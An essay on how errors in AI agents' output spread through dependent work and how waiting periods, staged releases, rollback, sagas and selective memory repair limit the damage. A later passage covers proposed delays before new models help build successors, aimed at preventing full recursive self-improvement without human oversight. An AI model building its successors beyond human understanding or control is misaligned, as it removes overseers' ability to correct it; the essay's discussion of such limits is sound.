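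Slightly wrong data can also stay hidden. Suppose the retailer's program had converted Canadian dollars, but at last year's exchange rate, so its Canadian totals were 2% too high. The sales report and the discount service would agree because both use the same totals. More dependents would make the wrong figure look better confirmed. Customers who received a discount by mistake would have little reason to complain.

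Even a small share of such errors can cause most of the total damage. Suppose b is 0.5, and a is 0.5 for nine errors in ten but 0.005 for the tenth. Errors with the higher a affect 2 pieces each on average, and those with the lower a affect 101. The overall average is about 12, and the hidden tenth of the errors accounts for 85% of it. When a is zero, errors are found only through review and other deliberate checks, so the original threshold applies again.

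Whoever finds an error also has to trace it to its source. If a manager notices that the sales report is wrong and someone corrects only the report, the faulty program continues to supply wrong totals to everything else that uses them.

The number of users matters too. Lopopolo's team sometimes has Codex write its own version of a small outside library. A library of a few thousand lines takes an afternoon. Codex can leave out the parts the team doesn't need, and agents can inspect and change the rest more easily. But many people have already used a popular library and found faults in it. When a Latent Space interviewer raised this, Lopopolo agreed that the team has to build confidence in the new code from zero.

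### What frequent releases have taught software teams

The idea of releasing quickly and repairing quickly is older than AI agents. DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, surveys software teams every year. In the foreword to its 2025 report, *State of AI-assisted Software Development*, Gene Kim recalls that many companies once dared to release software only once a year, after long planning and hundreds of manual steps, and that the releases still caused chaos. Research in 2013 suggested that reliability required smaller, much more frequent releases. Engineers know what to remove when a release with a single change breaks something, but they may have to search through hundreds of changes if the release contains a year's work.

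Kim says this worked only for teams with automated tests, close monitoring of live systems and software whose parts people could change independently. He also argues that when AI speeds up development, the systems that control it must speed up too. This is close to the condition in the case for a limit, but Kim draws the opposite conclusion about what to do.

OpenAI's project follows only part of this tradition. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests averages about 670 lines each, which is a lot for a person to check. The team also doesn't release every merged change immediately, because a person starts each release and someone must approve a basic test of the application before users receive it. Under the merge-first policy, errors therefore reach other code before they can reach users.

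DORA measures instability by how many releases need immediate repair and how many unplanned releases follow an incident. In its 2024 survey, every 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2% increase in instability and a 1.5% fall in throughput, the rate at which changes reach users. In its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, greater AI use was associated with higher throughput, but still with higher instability. Heavier AI users also reported better code quality. DORA suspects that AI adds to instability partly by producing larger changes, which are harder to review.

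DORA also tested an argument very similar to Lopopolo's. If AI lets teams repair bugs so quickly that users barely notice them, instability should do less harm among people who use AI more. DORA found no evidence of this. Instability was still associated with worse product performance and more burnout.

This counts against merging first, but not decisively. DORA compares survey answers at one point in time, so it cannot show what caused the differences. It measured how often people turn to AI, rely on it and trust it, not whether they let agents merge without approval. The answers also date from June and July 2025, before Codex wrote the first line of OpenAI's product.

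Some of DORA's other results are more favourable to quick correction. AI use was associated with a larger gain in team performance where people used rollback more often, and with a larger gain in product performance where they worked in small batches. DORA doesn't find that rollback reduces instability, so rollback seems to help teams cope with failures more than it prevents them.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) treats instability as an early cost that most companies will get past. Part of this cost is a "verification tax", the time developers spend checking generated code. Newer data partly fit this forecast. Confident Commit's *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026) draws on more than 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026, collected by CircleCI, which sells tools for such runs. The pass rate for runs on shared code has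 recovered from a five-year low, and developers repair broken shared code sooner. These runs detect only errors that the tests cover, so they can't show whether hidden errors have become rarer.

Most of the teams in CircleCI's data still aren't delivering software any faster. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* similarly reports that the use of AI assistants coincided with 98% more merged pull requests but no improvement in the company's overall delivery. If faster merging doesn't get finished work to users sooner, waiting for a review does less harm than Lopopolo assumes.

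### Better checks instead of lower speed

In *Agents Don't Need to Slow Down. They Need to Learn* (2026), a direct reply to Zechner, an AI agent called Bob accepts that human review can't keep up but rejects a limit on speed. Bob argues that a team of 50 engineers adopts automated tests and code review rather than being told to slow down. Bob's changes must pass more than ten automatic checks, and it gets reminders from a collection of over 130 lessons from past failures when a similar situation arises.

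All the figures in the post come from the agent itself, and they are weak evidence of correctness. Another model grades each session by its "forward progress", which a session can achieve while adding an unnoticed error. The lessons prevent known mistakes from recurring, but they can't cover mistakes nobody has recognised yet. Bob still depends on reviewers, and one lesson covers how to make progress while waiting for them.

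*Agentic Code Quality* (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument. It recommends many different automated checks, with people stepping in mainly when one fails. One of these checks is mutation testing, which makes small deliberate changes to a program to see whether its tests detect them. This is a good way to find weak tests, but it works on existing code. The retailer's program had no currency conversion to alter, so mutation testing could easily have missed the omission.

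When changes arrive faster than the checks can handle, *Agentic Code Quality* gives three options: add checking capacity, slow the agents or accept lower quality. It says teams must be ready to do all three, so the dispute with Zechner is partly about which to try first. Better checks are the more attractive choice where more computing power can provide them, as with tests and agent reviews.

Established companies are also investing in checks. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify responded to the increase by changing its testing, monitoring, rollback capacity and automated maintenance.

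### How far OpenAI's example extends

OpenAI's product is a favourable case for merging first. Its users are hundreds of OpenAI employees and some outside testers, who probably report faults more readily and lose less from them than paying customers would. It is a desktop application, so it doesn't need the constant availability of a payment system. The engineers also started with an empty project and could arrange everything around Codex. Lopopolo warns that other teams shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment. He doesn't report how many errors reached users or how long they lasted, so we can't tell whether they really were easy to correct.

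The project is still evidence against Zechner's most pessimistic prediction, that two people with agents can make a codebase unmanageable within weeks. Three people with agents worked for five months, and their output per person rose as the team grew. According to Tessl, each new engineer made the team faster within two weeks, whereas one would expect new engineers to slow the team down if the codebase were badly tangled. But OpenAI also released several better models during this time, which could have kept output rising even if the code was getting harder to change. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how the design of a product written entirely by agents will hold up over years.

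## The case for delaying reliance instead of slowing the agent

Zechner would slow agents to the speed of review, and Lopopolo would let other work build on the agents' output at once. A company can also let agents work at full speed but keep everyone else from relying on their output until someone has checked it or a set time has passed. Gmail's "undo send" works this way. Gmail can't recall a sent message, so it holds each one for up to 30 seconds to let the writer cancel it before anyone reads it.

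The retailer could have held back its sales totals in the same way. If the sales report and the discount service had been unable to read the new totals until Friday, Thursday's review would have caught the error before it reached a customer. A 48-hour wait after Monday's merge would have been too short, because the totals would have become available on Wednesday, a day before the reviewer finished.

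The main difference between a waiting period and approval is that work in a waiting period goes out even if nobody checks it, while work that needs approval is held until someone does.

### What a wait does to the growth of errors

In the growth model, a wait lowers the dependence rate without touching the agent's output. Let w be the waiting period in days. People look for errors during the wait at rate d, so the chance that an error is still hidden when the wait ends is e^(-dw). If every piece of work has to wait before others can build on it, the dependence rate b shrinks by this factor:

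average affected set = d / (d - b × e^(-dw)), if d is greater than b × e^(-dw)

Dependent work has to wait too. If only the agent's original change waits, fewer errors get out, but those that do spread as fast as before. The table uses b = 0.5 and a wait of two days.

| Detection rate (d) | Average affected set with no wait | Only the agent's change waits | Every piece waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
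| 0.6 | 6 | 2.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.4 | No finite value | No finite value | 2.28 |
| 0.25 | No finite value | No finite value | No finite value |

At a detection rate of 0.25, waiting a week before relying on each piece would bring the average down to about 1.5. If no one checks the work, the detection rate is zero and waiting doesn't help, because e^(-dw) is 1 however long the wait is.

Delaying reliance solves the problem of slow review, but it doesn't give reviewers more time in total. Suppose agents produce 25 changes per day and the retailer's reviewer can read 20. The backlog grows by five changes per day, so after 12 days the reviewer is three days behind, and a three-day wait starts to run out before anyone has read the change. The retailer could hold every change until it has been reviewed, but the backlog would keep growing for as long as the agents kept up that pace.

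Delaying reliance is harder when the agent's next task builds on its own held work. Making the agent wait for review slows it down, which the approach was meant to avoid, but letting it continue means errors can spread through its later work before anyone looks. This does less harm than errors spreading through other people's work, because the company can throw the whole batch away and lose mainly computing time. But the batch can get large. At 20 changes per day and a three-day wait, 60 changes are waiting at any moment, and rejecting an early one may spoil many of those after it.

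### Staged release and feature flags

A staged release lets a few users rely on a change before the rest do. Engineers install the new version on servers that handle, say, 1% of customers, and leave the old version running for everyone else. For a set period, perhaps a day, they compare the two versions' error rates, speed and sales. If the new version does no worse, they raise its share to 10%, then 50%, then 100%, with another observation period at each stage. If it does worse, they move its customers back to the old version.

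Larger stages can reveal rarer faults. If the retailer takes 100,000 orders per day and a fault spoils one order in 1,000, the 1% stage will produce about one spoiled order a day, which is easy to overlook. The 10% stage will produce about ten. Small stages limit the damage from common faults, but rare ones may go unnoticed until many customers have the new version.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its Windows customers at once, rather than in stages, and withdrew it after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, and many couldn't start up to receive the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of those computers first and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed. The company has since adopted staged releases for such updates.

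Crashes are easy to observe, but the retailer's program ran normally while producing wrong totals. If engineers had watched only error rates and speed, they would have missed the problem at every stage. The choice of first users matters too. If the retailer had started with staff at its US office, the first stage would have missed the error because none of them would have paid in Canadian dollars.

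A feature flag is a switch in the code that turns a function on or off without a new release. The retailer could merge its discount service with the flag off, then turn it on for staff and later for a small share of customers. If something went wrong, it could turn the service off within seconds. But a flag mainly delays reliance by customers, because programmers can build on merged code while its flag is off.

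For an error like the retailer's, it would have been better to run the new program without using its results. Engineers could have compared its totals with the finance department's for a week, including those for the Canadian accounts. This can expose an error before anyone relies on the output, provided the finance department's figures don't come from the same program.

### Waiting before adopting new packages

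Most software includes packages, ready-made pieces of code that other people publish and update. Agents install packages as they work, so they can bring in faults that neither they nor their users wrote. Many programming tools now let a company set a minimum age in days for package versions. The tool then installs the newest version that is old enough.

Waiting before installing new package versions works well against attacks that someone discovers quickly. On 8 September 2025, attackers published malicious versions of 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads per week, including chalk and debug. Aikido, a security company that scans new packages automatically, noticed the malicious code, and the worst of the attack was over within hours. A company with a one-day wait would not have installed those versions.

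Other attacks stay hidden for longer than any wait a company is likely to choose. In February 2024, an attacker published a version of xz, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, that contained a backdoor. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor almost five weeks later while investigating why logins on a test system took half a second longer than usual. A seven-day wait would have ended almost four weeks before he found it.

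Freund made his discovery while using an edition of Debian that receives new versions before the main one does. This raises an obvious objection to waiting periods, that someone has to use a new version first. Merging first and correcting later relies on wide use to expose errors, and a waiting period suspends that use.

Suppose 1,000 companies use a package, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance per day of noticing a fault in a new version once it adopts it. If all of them adopt it immediately, it will take about a day on average for someone to notice the fault. If 990 of them wait a week, the other ten have only about a 7% chance of finding the fault in that time, so the 990 will probably adopt the faulty version anyway.

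Scanners such as Aikido's weaken this objection because they examine new versions without relying on them. Linux distributions that give new versions to volunteers first also weaken it. But scanners mostly look for signs of an attack and are much less likely to notice that a new version of a tax package rounds amounts incorrectly, so the objection still applies to ordinary mistakes.

### Fixes have to wait too

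A waiting period delays fixes as well as errors. In December 2021, most companies learned of a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used package for recording what a program does, after attackers had begun exploiting it. A company that waited seven days before installing the repaired version would have stayed vulnerable for another week. But the first repair was incomplete, and a second followed within days, so even urgent fixes can need checking.

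Companies can exempt security fixes from the wait, but this gives attackers a reason to label a malicious version a security fix. Someone then has to confirm that the fix is real, and that check takes the same scarce attention as any other review.

Corrections to agents' work raise the same problem. If the three-day wait had also applied to the retailer's corrected program, the exposure time would have grown from 96 hours to 168. Rollback avoids this delay because the earlier version has already waited. A sensible rule would therefore let engineers return to an old version immediately but hold back new code, even when it is a repair.

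### npm's rules for removing a package

Some errors will go unnoticed however long people wait before relying on the work, so they also have to decide whether an author may withdraw work that others already depend on. npm, which runs the main public registry of JavaScript packages, had to settle this after a programmer, Azer Koçulu, withdrew all his packages in March 2016 in a dispute over the name of one of them. They included left-pad, 11 lines of code that add characters to the start of text. A great many projects depended on left-pad, often through other packages and without their owners' knowledge, and could no longer be built. npm restored it about two hours later.

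left-pad had nothing wrong with it, so its removal caused all of the damage. In an apology quoted by ADTmag (2016), npm acknowledged that one author withdrawing a package could break thousands of projects that depend on it, and that it should have been prepared for this.

InfoQ's *Npm Updates Policy on Removing Packages* (2016) describes the rules that followed. Authors could withdraw a version freely for 24 hours. After that, they had to ask npm's support staff, who would refuse if anything depended on the version. In one of npm's examples, an author publishes a major new version and discovers a serious vulnerability an hour later. She can withdraw that version, but she can't simply withdraw the older ones that other packages rely on.

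npm now lets authors remove a new package within 72 hours, but only if no other package in the public registry depends on it. The earlier rule used elapsed time as a rough guide to how many people might rely on a package, while the current one also checks for dependents from the start. In January 2020, npm began to let authors remove older packages without contacting support if the packages have no dependents in the public registry, few recent downloads and a single owner.

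An author who no longer qualifies can mark the package as deprecated, which leaves it in place and shows a warning to anyone who installs it. This discourages new dependents without breaking existing ones. In the growth model, deprecation lowers b but doesn't shrink the affected set.

npm can apply such a rule because it has a list of which public packages depend on which. Even this list is incomplete. npm gave the example of a company whose private applications use a package but don't count as dependents because the company never published them. A retailer has no list at all of the managers who have read a sales report.

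Some errors can't be undone even if a reviewer catches them within a minute. npm's *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!* explains that several thousand copies of the registry receive each new public package within two or three seconds. Anyone who publishes a password by mistake should change it, since withdrawing the package won't make it secret again. An agent that can publish packages could make the same mistake, and only a wait before publication would give a reviewer time to prevent it.

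### Cancelling trades on US stock exchanges

Stock exchanges face the same question at much higher speed. A trader who buys shares may sell them again within seconds, and the next buyer may do the same. If an exchange cancels the first trade, the later trades depend on a purchase that no longer exists.

US exchanges adopted common rules for cancelling "clearly erroneous" trades in 2010, after a sudden crash that May. Under the rules in force in 2012, a firm generally had to ask for a review within 30 minutes of the trade. An exchange acting on its own initiative was expected to decide within about 30 minutes of detecting the error or, in exceptional cases, before trading opened the next day. The price also had to differ enough from normal. During regular trading hours, the required difference was 10% for shares priced up to $25, 5% for those up to $50 and 3% for more expensive ones, or 30%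 if an event affected 20 or more stocks.

On 1 August 2012 these rules did little to help Knight Capital, a large US trading firm. Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight servers for routing orders. The code reused an old feature flag, and on the eighth server that flag switched on a function Knight had stopped using years earlier. The old function kept sending orders after earlier ones had already been filled. When engineers tried to fix this by removing the new code from the other seven servers, those servers started doing the same.

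Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Because so many stocks were involved, the 30% threshold applied, and the exchange cancelled trades in only six. Knight had to keep or sell off the rest of what it had bought, and lost more than $460 million.

Unlike npm, an exchange can't look up who has relied on a trade, so its cancellation rules use a deadline and a price threshold instead. The short deadline limits how many later trades a cancellation can upset. The price threshold protects people who had no reason to suspect a mistake, such as someone who sold to Knight at 2% above the usual price. The rules therefore left most of the loss with Knight, which had made the error. A company whose agent causes an error may not face the same pressure to be careful, because the people who relied on the agent's work often bear part of the loss.

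In 2013, US exchanges also began using price bands, which block trades too far from recent prices. A blocked trade doesn't have to be cancelled later because nobody has acted on it, and the same reasoning supports a wait before reliance. The bands would have stopped the most extreme of Knight's trades but not the millions at ordinary prices.

### Waiting before a new AI model helps build the next

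AI companies use their models to write code, prepare training data and run experiments for later models. If a model has an unnoticed flaw, its successor may be dependent work. For example, a model that wrongly discards certain training examples could leave a gap in the next model's abilities, and fixing it might require expensive retraining.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a delay at this point. One of his five principles for US legislation is a speed limit on AI improving itself. Under this limit, a model significantly more capable than earlier ones could not help improve future frontier models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that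 model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may grow.

Amodei's reason for a delay is to limit how fast AI improves itself. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors, which build theirs, without human intervention or understanding. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026), he argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on the next generation immediately. Giving people time to find a model's faults is a different purpose, although one delay could serve both. Amodei came closer to the argument about review in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026),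 where he wanted capabilities to advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that a wait of this kind lasting 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimate is based on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if applied throughout the period of rapid progress, would postpone the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

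Anthropic has also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. This delay is separate from the 14-day wait, which restricts the use of a model that already exists. The AI Futures Project estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

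*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model to calculate how waiting periods would affect the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei, in his September essay, hoped for an extra year or two. Their figures don't independently support Lifland's, because both depend on the same model of how AI will progress.

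Häggström (2026) objects more strongly in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If six more generations of models remain before people lose control, and all progress stops during each wait, six 14-day waits gain 84 days. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop building such models, and criticises Amodei for being willing to adopt the longer wait only if competitors do too.

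Forecasters have also compared waiting with limiting the amount of work. A "deployment lag" requires researchers to use older models, while a "compute cap" limits the share of a company's computing power used to make models more capable. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as similarly good or slightly better. Politics aside, it favours using both, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more lasting benefits.

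All these estimates measure how much a wait slows AI development. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is modest because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. This makes a wait less useful for slowing progress but more practical for finding faults, because the company's development slows only a little while it looks for them.

To illustrate how much a company might find during the wait, suppose testers find a certain kind of flaw at a constant rate, after 30 days on average. They would find 37% of such flaws within 14 days, 86% within 60 and 95% within 90. This assumes that they test throughout the wait. The wait itself doesn't require testing, but two of Amodei's other principles do. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model.

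Some flaws may appear only when a model does AI research, which the wait postpones. Testers could look for these flaws by giving the model trial research tasks and keeping the results out of any future model. Otherwise the flaws would still be hidden on the fifteenth day, when the model could start work on its successor.

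## Can an error be removed once other work depends on it?

Zechner and Lopopolo disagree most about what happens once other work depends on an error. Zechner expects errors to become harder to remove as the codebase grows, until nobody can clean it up. Lopopolo's policy is based on the assumption that corrections will continue to take little effort. A waiting period postpones the problem, but the problem returns if the error is still there when the wait ends. Computer scientists have studied this problem since at least the 1970s, first in databases and in programs that exchange messages.

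### Cascading aborts in databases

A database groups related changes into a transaction. Committing the transaction makes all its changes final, and aborting it cancels them all. Cancelling gets harder when a second transaction has already read what the first one wrote.

Suppose the retailer's database shows ten winter coats in stock. One transaction records a delivery of 40 more, bringing the stock to 50. Before the first transaction commits, a second reads that figure and reserves 30 coats for the Toronto shop. A third reads the reservation and books space for 30 coats on a truck. Then a clerk notices that the delivery contained boots, and the first transaction aborts. The stock goes back to ten, so the reservation covers coats that don't exist and the second transaction must abort too. The third must then abort as well, although it never read the stock figure. This chain is called a cascading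 abort. UNSW's *Schedule Properties*, a set of course slides, gives a similar example in which the last transaction to abort shares no data with the first.

A database can make each transaction wait to commit until every transaction it has read from has committed. It can then cancel all three, but the cascade still happens. A stricter rule prevents the cascade by letting transactions read only committed data. The second transaction would then have found ten coats and reserved at most ten. The University of Washington's *Avoiding Cascading Aborts* gives two reasons for the stricter rule: it avoids complex bookkeeping and "an uncontrolled number of forced aborts". However, fewer transactions can run at the same time under this rule, according to UNSW.

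Under the stricter rule, a transaction cannot use data until the transaction that wrote it has committed. This works in a database because the wait is usually only moments, but errors in agents' work can take much longer to appear. The retailer accepted the faulty program on Monday, which in database terms committed it. The sales report used the program's totals after that, so it complied with the rule and was still wrong. The rule helps only when someone withdraws faulty work before it is accepted.

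### The domino effect

In 1975 Brian Randell, a computer scientist at Newcastle University, described a related problem in programs that run at the same time and exchange messages. His paper, republished as *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978), dealt with mistakes in program design as well as hardware faults, so it is closer to the problem of agents' errors than research that covers only crashes.

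Each program saves its state from time to time so that it can return to an earlier point. If the programs don't coordinate their saves, a single error can leave all of them unable to recover. *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) calls this the domino effect. The following example has two agents that each save every two hours.

| Time | Pricing agent | Tax agent |
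|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Starts work | Starts work |
| 10:00 | Saves its state | |
| 10:30 | Sends prices | Uses the prices |
| 11:00 | | Saves its state |
| 11:30 | Uses the tax rates | Sends tax rates |
| 12:00 | Saves its state | |
| 12:30 | Sends new prices | Uses the new prices |
| 13:00 | | Saves its state |
| 13:30 | Uses the new tax rates | Sends new tax rates |

At 13:45 an engineer discovers that the tax agent made a mistake at 13:15. The tax agent returns to its 13:00 save, which cancels the rates it sent at 13:30. The pricing agent has already used those rates, so it returns to 12:00. That cancels the prices it sent at 12:30, so the tax agent has to return to 11:00. Cancelling the messages from 11:30 and 10:30 has the same effect. Undoing a half-hour-old mistake therefore sends the pricing agent back to 10:00 and the tax agent back to the start of the day.

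*Reliability Issues in Computing System Design* (Randell, Lee and Treleaven, 1978) describes three programs that have each saved their state three times since the start. If the first program fails, it returns to its latest save and the others carry on. If the third fails, all three return to the beginning. Engineers can therefore learn little from the number of saves about how much work an error will undo. They also need to know which programs have used which others' output since each save.

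Randell proposed coordinating the saves. The programs save their states when they begin joint work, and none leaves it until all are ready. If both agents in the example had saved at 13:00, they could have returned to that point and lost 45 minutes. But coordination makes faster programs wait for slower ones, which is the kind of delay Lopopolo's team wants to avoid.

Randell and colleagues make one exception. If the recipient doesn't rely on the accuracy of a message, perhaps because it only monitors another program's progress, the recipient doesn't have to go back when the sender does.

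### Output, sagas and compensation

Rollback can spread only among things that can return to an earlier state. A bank can restore its records, but it can't make a customer return cash from a machine. Recovery systems therefore hold back output to the outside world until they can no longer roll back the state that produced it. A cash machine should pay out only after the bank has permanently recorded the withdrawal. Otherwise a crash could erase the record of the withdrawal after the customer had left with the money. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, divides recovery techniques into those that only restore saved states and those that also replay a log of events, and the rule applies to both.

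The rule prevents a crash from contradicting output that a system has already sent to the outside world, but it doesn't make that output correct. If a faulty program calculates too high a balance, the bank will store that balance permanently and then pay out too much. Randell and colleagues note that nobody would need compensation if a system never released an incorrect result, but they call this solution impracticable.

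*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) uses compensation to solve a different problem, which is that long database transactions can hold up many shorter ones. A saga splits a long transaction into a series of short ones so that other transactions can run in between. If a later step fails, the database runs compensating transactions for the completed steps. For example, a travel company can book a flight, then a hotel, then a car. If no car is available, it cancels the hotel and the flight.

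Because each step takes effect immediately, other work can depend on it before the saga has finished. Randell and colleagues had described this problem in a stock-control system that receives a message that some items have left the warehouse, which later turns out to be false. A second message recording replacement items can correct the count. But if the system has meanwhile recalculated its ideal stock levels or ordered new supplies, correcting the count is not enough. People can try to work out the remaining corrections by hand, but they need to understand how information moves through the whole organisation and have a complete record of what the system received and sent. Randell and colleagues say that in practice nobody expects such corrections to be complete.

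AI agents make sagas harder to write because an agent chooses its steps as it works, so a developer can't list the cancellations in advance. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) therefore log every tool the agent uses. When a run fails and neither a retry nor an alternative tool works, their software uses the log to work out the order of events, then compensates later steps before the ones they depended on. On complex problems, methods in which a language model plans the recovery used at least 1.5 times as much time and computing.

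If the software can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. It is risky because the tools without a compensation include harmless ones, such as those that read files, and some of the most consequential, such as those that send emails.

A more capable agent wouldn't remove the need for compensation. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) point out that an agent can always restore its own context to an earlier point, but can only partly restore the outside world. They prove that no algorithm can avoid the effort of compensating for a conflicting action, or undo an action that has no compensation. The proof follows almost directly from their definitions, but it implies that companies can reduce this effort only by changing the tools or the order of work, for instance by adding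 a cancel function or leaving irreversible steps until last.

Zhai and colleagues also tested a rule for agents whose users change their instructions midway. The agent returns to the point just before the first action that conflicts with the new instructions. In an experiment of 1,008 runs, the rule matched the quality of starting again while wasting 14.6 times fewer steps. But it undoes everything after the conflict, including unrelated steps. That is acceptable inside one agent's run, but it would do much more damage in a shared project, where most of the later work may belong to other people.

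### What an undo does to later work

If the retailer tried to fix its currency error by restoring Monday's copy of its database on Friday, it would remove four days of real orders along with the wrong totals. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this kind of loss on a small scale. An agent edited a text file, another writer sometimes edited it afterwards, and the researchers then tried to remove the agent's edit.

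The researchers tested three recovery methods on four versions of a file, which differed in their characters and line endings. They tried each method on each version in four scenarios, which gave 48 observations. In the first scenario, nobody edited the file after the agent. In the second, someone later edited a separate paragraph, and in the third, someone later edited the line the agent had changed. In the fourth, the software couldn't save a copy before the agent's edit. The simplest method restores the whole copy saved before the agent's edit. A more cautious one does so only if the file hasn't changed since that edit. The third, a three-way merge, compares the file before the agent's edit, just after it and now, then reverses the agent's edit while keeping later changes elsewhere.

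| Scenario | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Recovered the original | Recovered the original | Recovered the original |
| Later edit to a separate paragraph | Erased the later work | Left the file for a person | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later work |
| Later edit to the same line | Erased the later work | Left the file for a person | Left the file for a person |
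| No earlier copy available | Agent's edit blocked | Agent's edit blocked | Agent's edit blocked |

All four versions of the file gave the same result in every case. Restoring the whole copy erased the later work in all eight cases where there was any. The three-way merge is clearly better, but it compares the positions of edits and can't detect whether one depends on another. If the agent puts a wrong sales figure in the first paragraph of a plan, and a manager adds a budget based on that figure in the third, a merge would remove the figure and keep the budget, which would count as a success by this experiment's measure.

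In Git, the most widely used system for tracking changes to code, an attempt to undo the agent's commit, or saved set of changes, removed a colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place. The command used moves the project's history back by one commit, and the colleague had added a commit after the agent's. The colleague's file was still on disk, so the work wasn't lost. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest one prevented the mistake. Git's revert command also avoids it, because the user names the commit to cancel.

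In the database test, an agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table also deleted the row. The database now looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so comparing it with the original would have shown nothing wrong. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a test of any undo should check both that the mistake is gone and that later work survived.

A narrower undo worked better. When the agent had changed a value in an existing row, the researchers restored the old value only if the row still contained the agent's value. This corrected the error even when someone had since edited a different row, and it kept the newer value if someone had edited the same row.

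Waghmare and Sufi aim to classify agents' actions by how far people can undo them. They give three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. A log of the agent's actions may meet only the first requirement.

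The researchers picked these cases to test particular claims about recovery, and the edits always came one after another, so the results show how an undo can fail but not how often. Recovery can also depend on details that an agent's user is unlikely to know. When the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab containing unsaved text, Chromium and Firefox restored the text from an ordinary text box, but Safari didn't.

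### Repairing only what depended on the error

The methods above restore an earlier state or reverse a single edit. Selective repair instead traces an error through later work, keeps whatever is still justified and redoes the rest. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for AI agents that keep memories between sessions.

Suppose an AI travel assistant has stored another customer's hotel budget under Maria's name. It uses the budget to search for hotels, recommends an expensive one and saves a memory that Maria likes luxury. Deleting the incorrect budget leaves the memory about luxury in place, while deleting all memories about Maria also removes her correct passport details and the record of her nut allergy.

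Wang and colleagues' software uses a record of which memories, messages and search results the agent used in each step. Once someone has identified the faulty memory, the software follows these links forward to every step and memory that may depend on it. It keeps later steps that have no link to the faulty memory, such as checking Maria's passport after reading the wrong budget.

The software then looks for independent support. Suppose the assistant had also concluded that Maria needs a hotel near the station, citing both the faulty memory and her train booking. The train booking is unaffected, so the conclusion can stay. Finally, the software deletes the faulty memory, deactivates unsupported memories that still repeat its contents, and redoes the affected steps that lead to the final answer.

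The researchers tested this on 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support in which a faulty memory had changed the agent's answer. They first checked whether the repaired agent answered correctly. When it did, they gave the same request to a fresh agent with the repaired memories and checked whether the error returned. The fourth column below combines the two results.

| Repair method | Right answer after repair | Error returned in repaired cases | Right both times, out of 150 | Average model calls |
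|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 94 | 5.7 |
| Language model decides what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 102 | 9.8 |
| Selective repair, but redo nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 117 | 24.0 |
| Delete all memories | 40.7% | 19.7% | 49 | 4.0 |

Selective repair gave the most correct answers immediately and used 41.8% fewer model calls than letting a language model choose the repairs. But it was right both immediately and later in fewer cases. Most of the errors that returned came from stale memories that the agent should have updated or deleted earlier. Redoing nearly every step gave the most lasting repair, at about four times the cost. If computing is cheap and a repeated error is expensive, a company should probably redo more steps than the trace requires.

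The test provides less evidence about the hardest part of the problem, cleaning up memories derived from other memories. The software considered 143 such memories, of which 141 had independent support, and deactivated none. In these cases, repairing the agent's memory mainly meant deleting the known fault and redoing the step that had produced it. The check for support is also lenient. If a plan sets both a destination and a budget, one unaffected source for the destination is enough to preserve the whole plan. Without the check, right answers rose to 88.0%, but the software wrongly removed 1.4% of the good memories and had to redo more steps.

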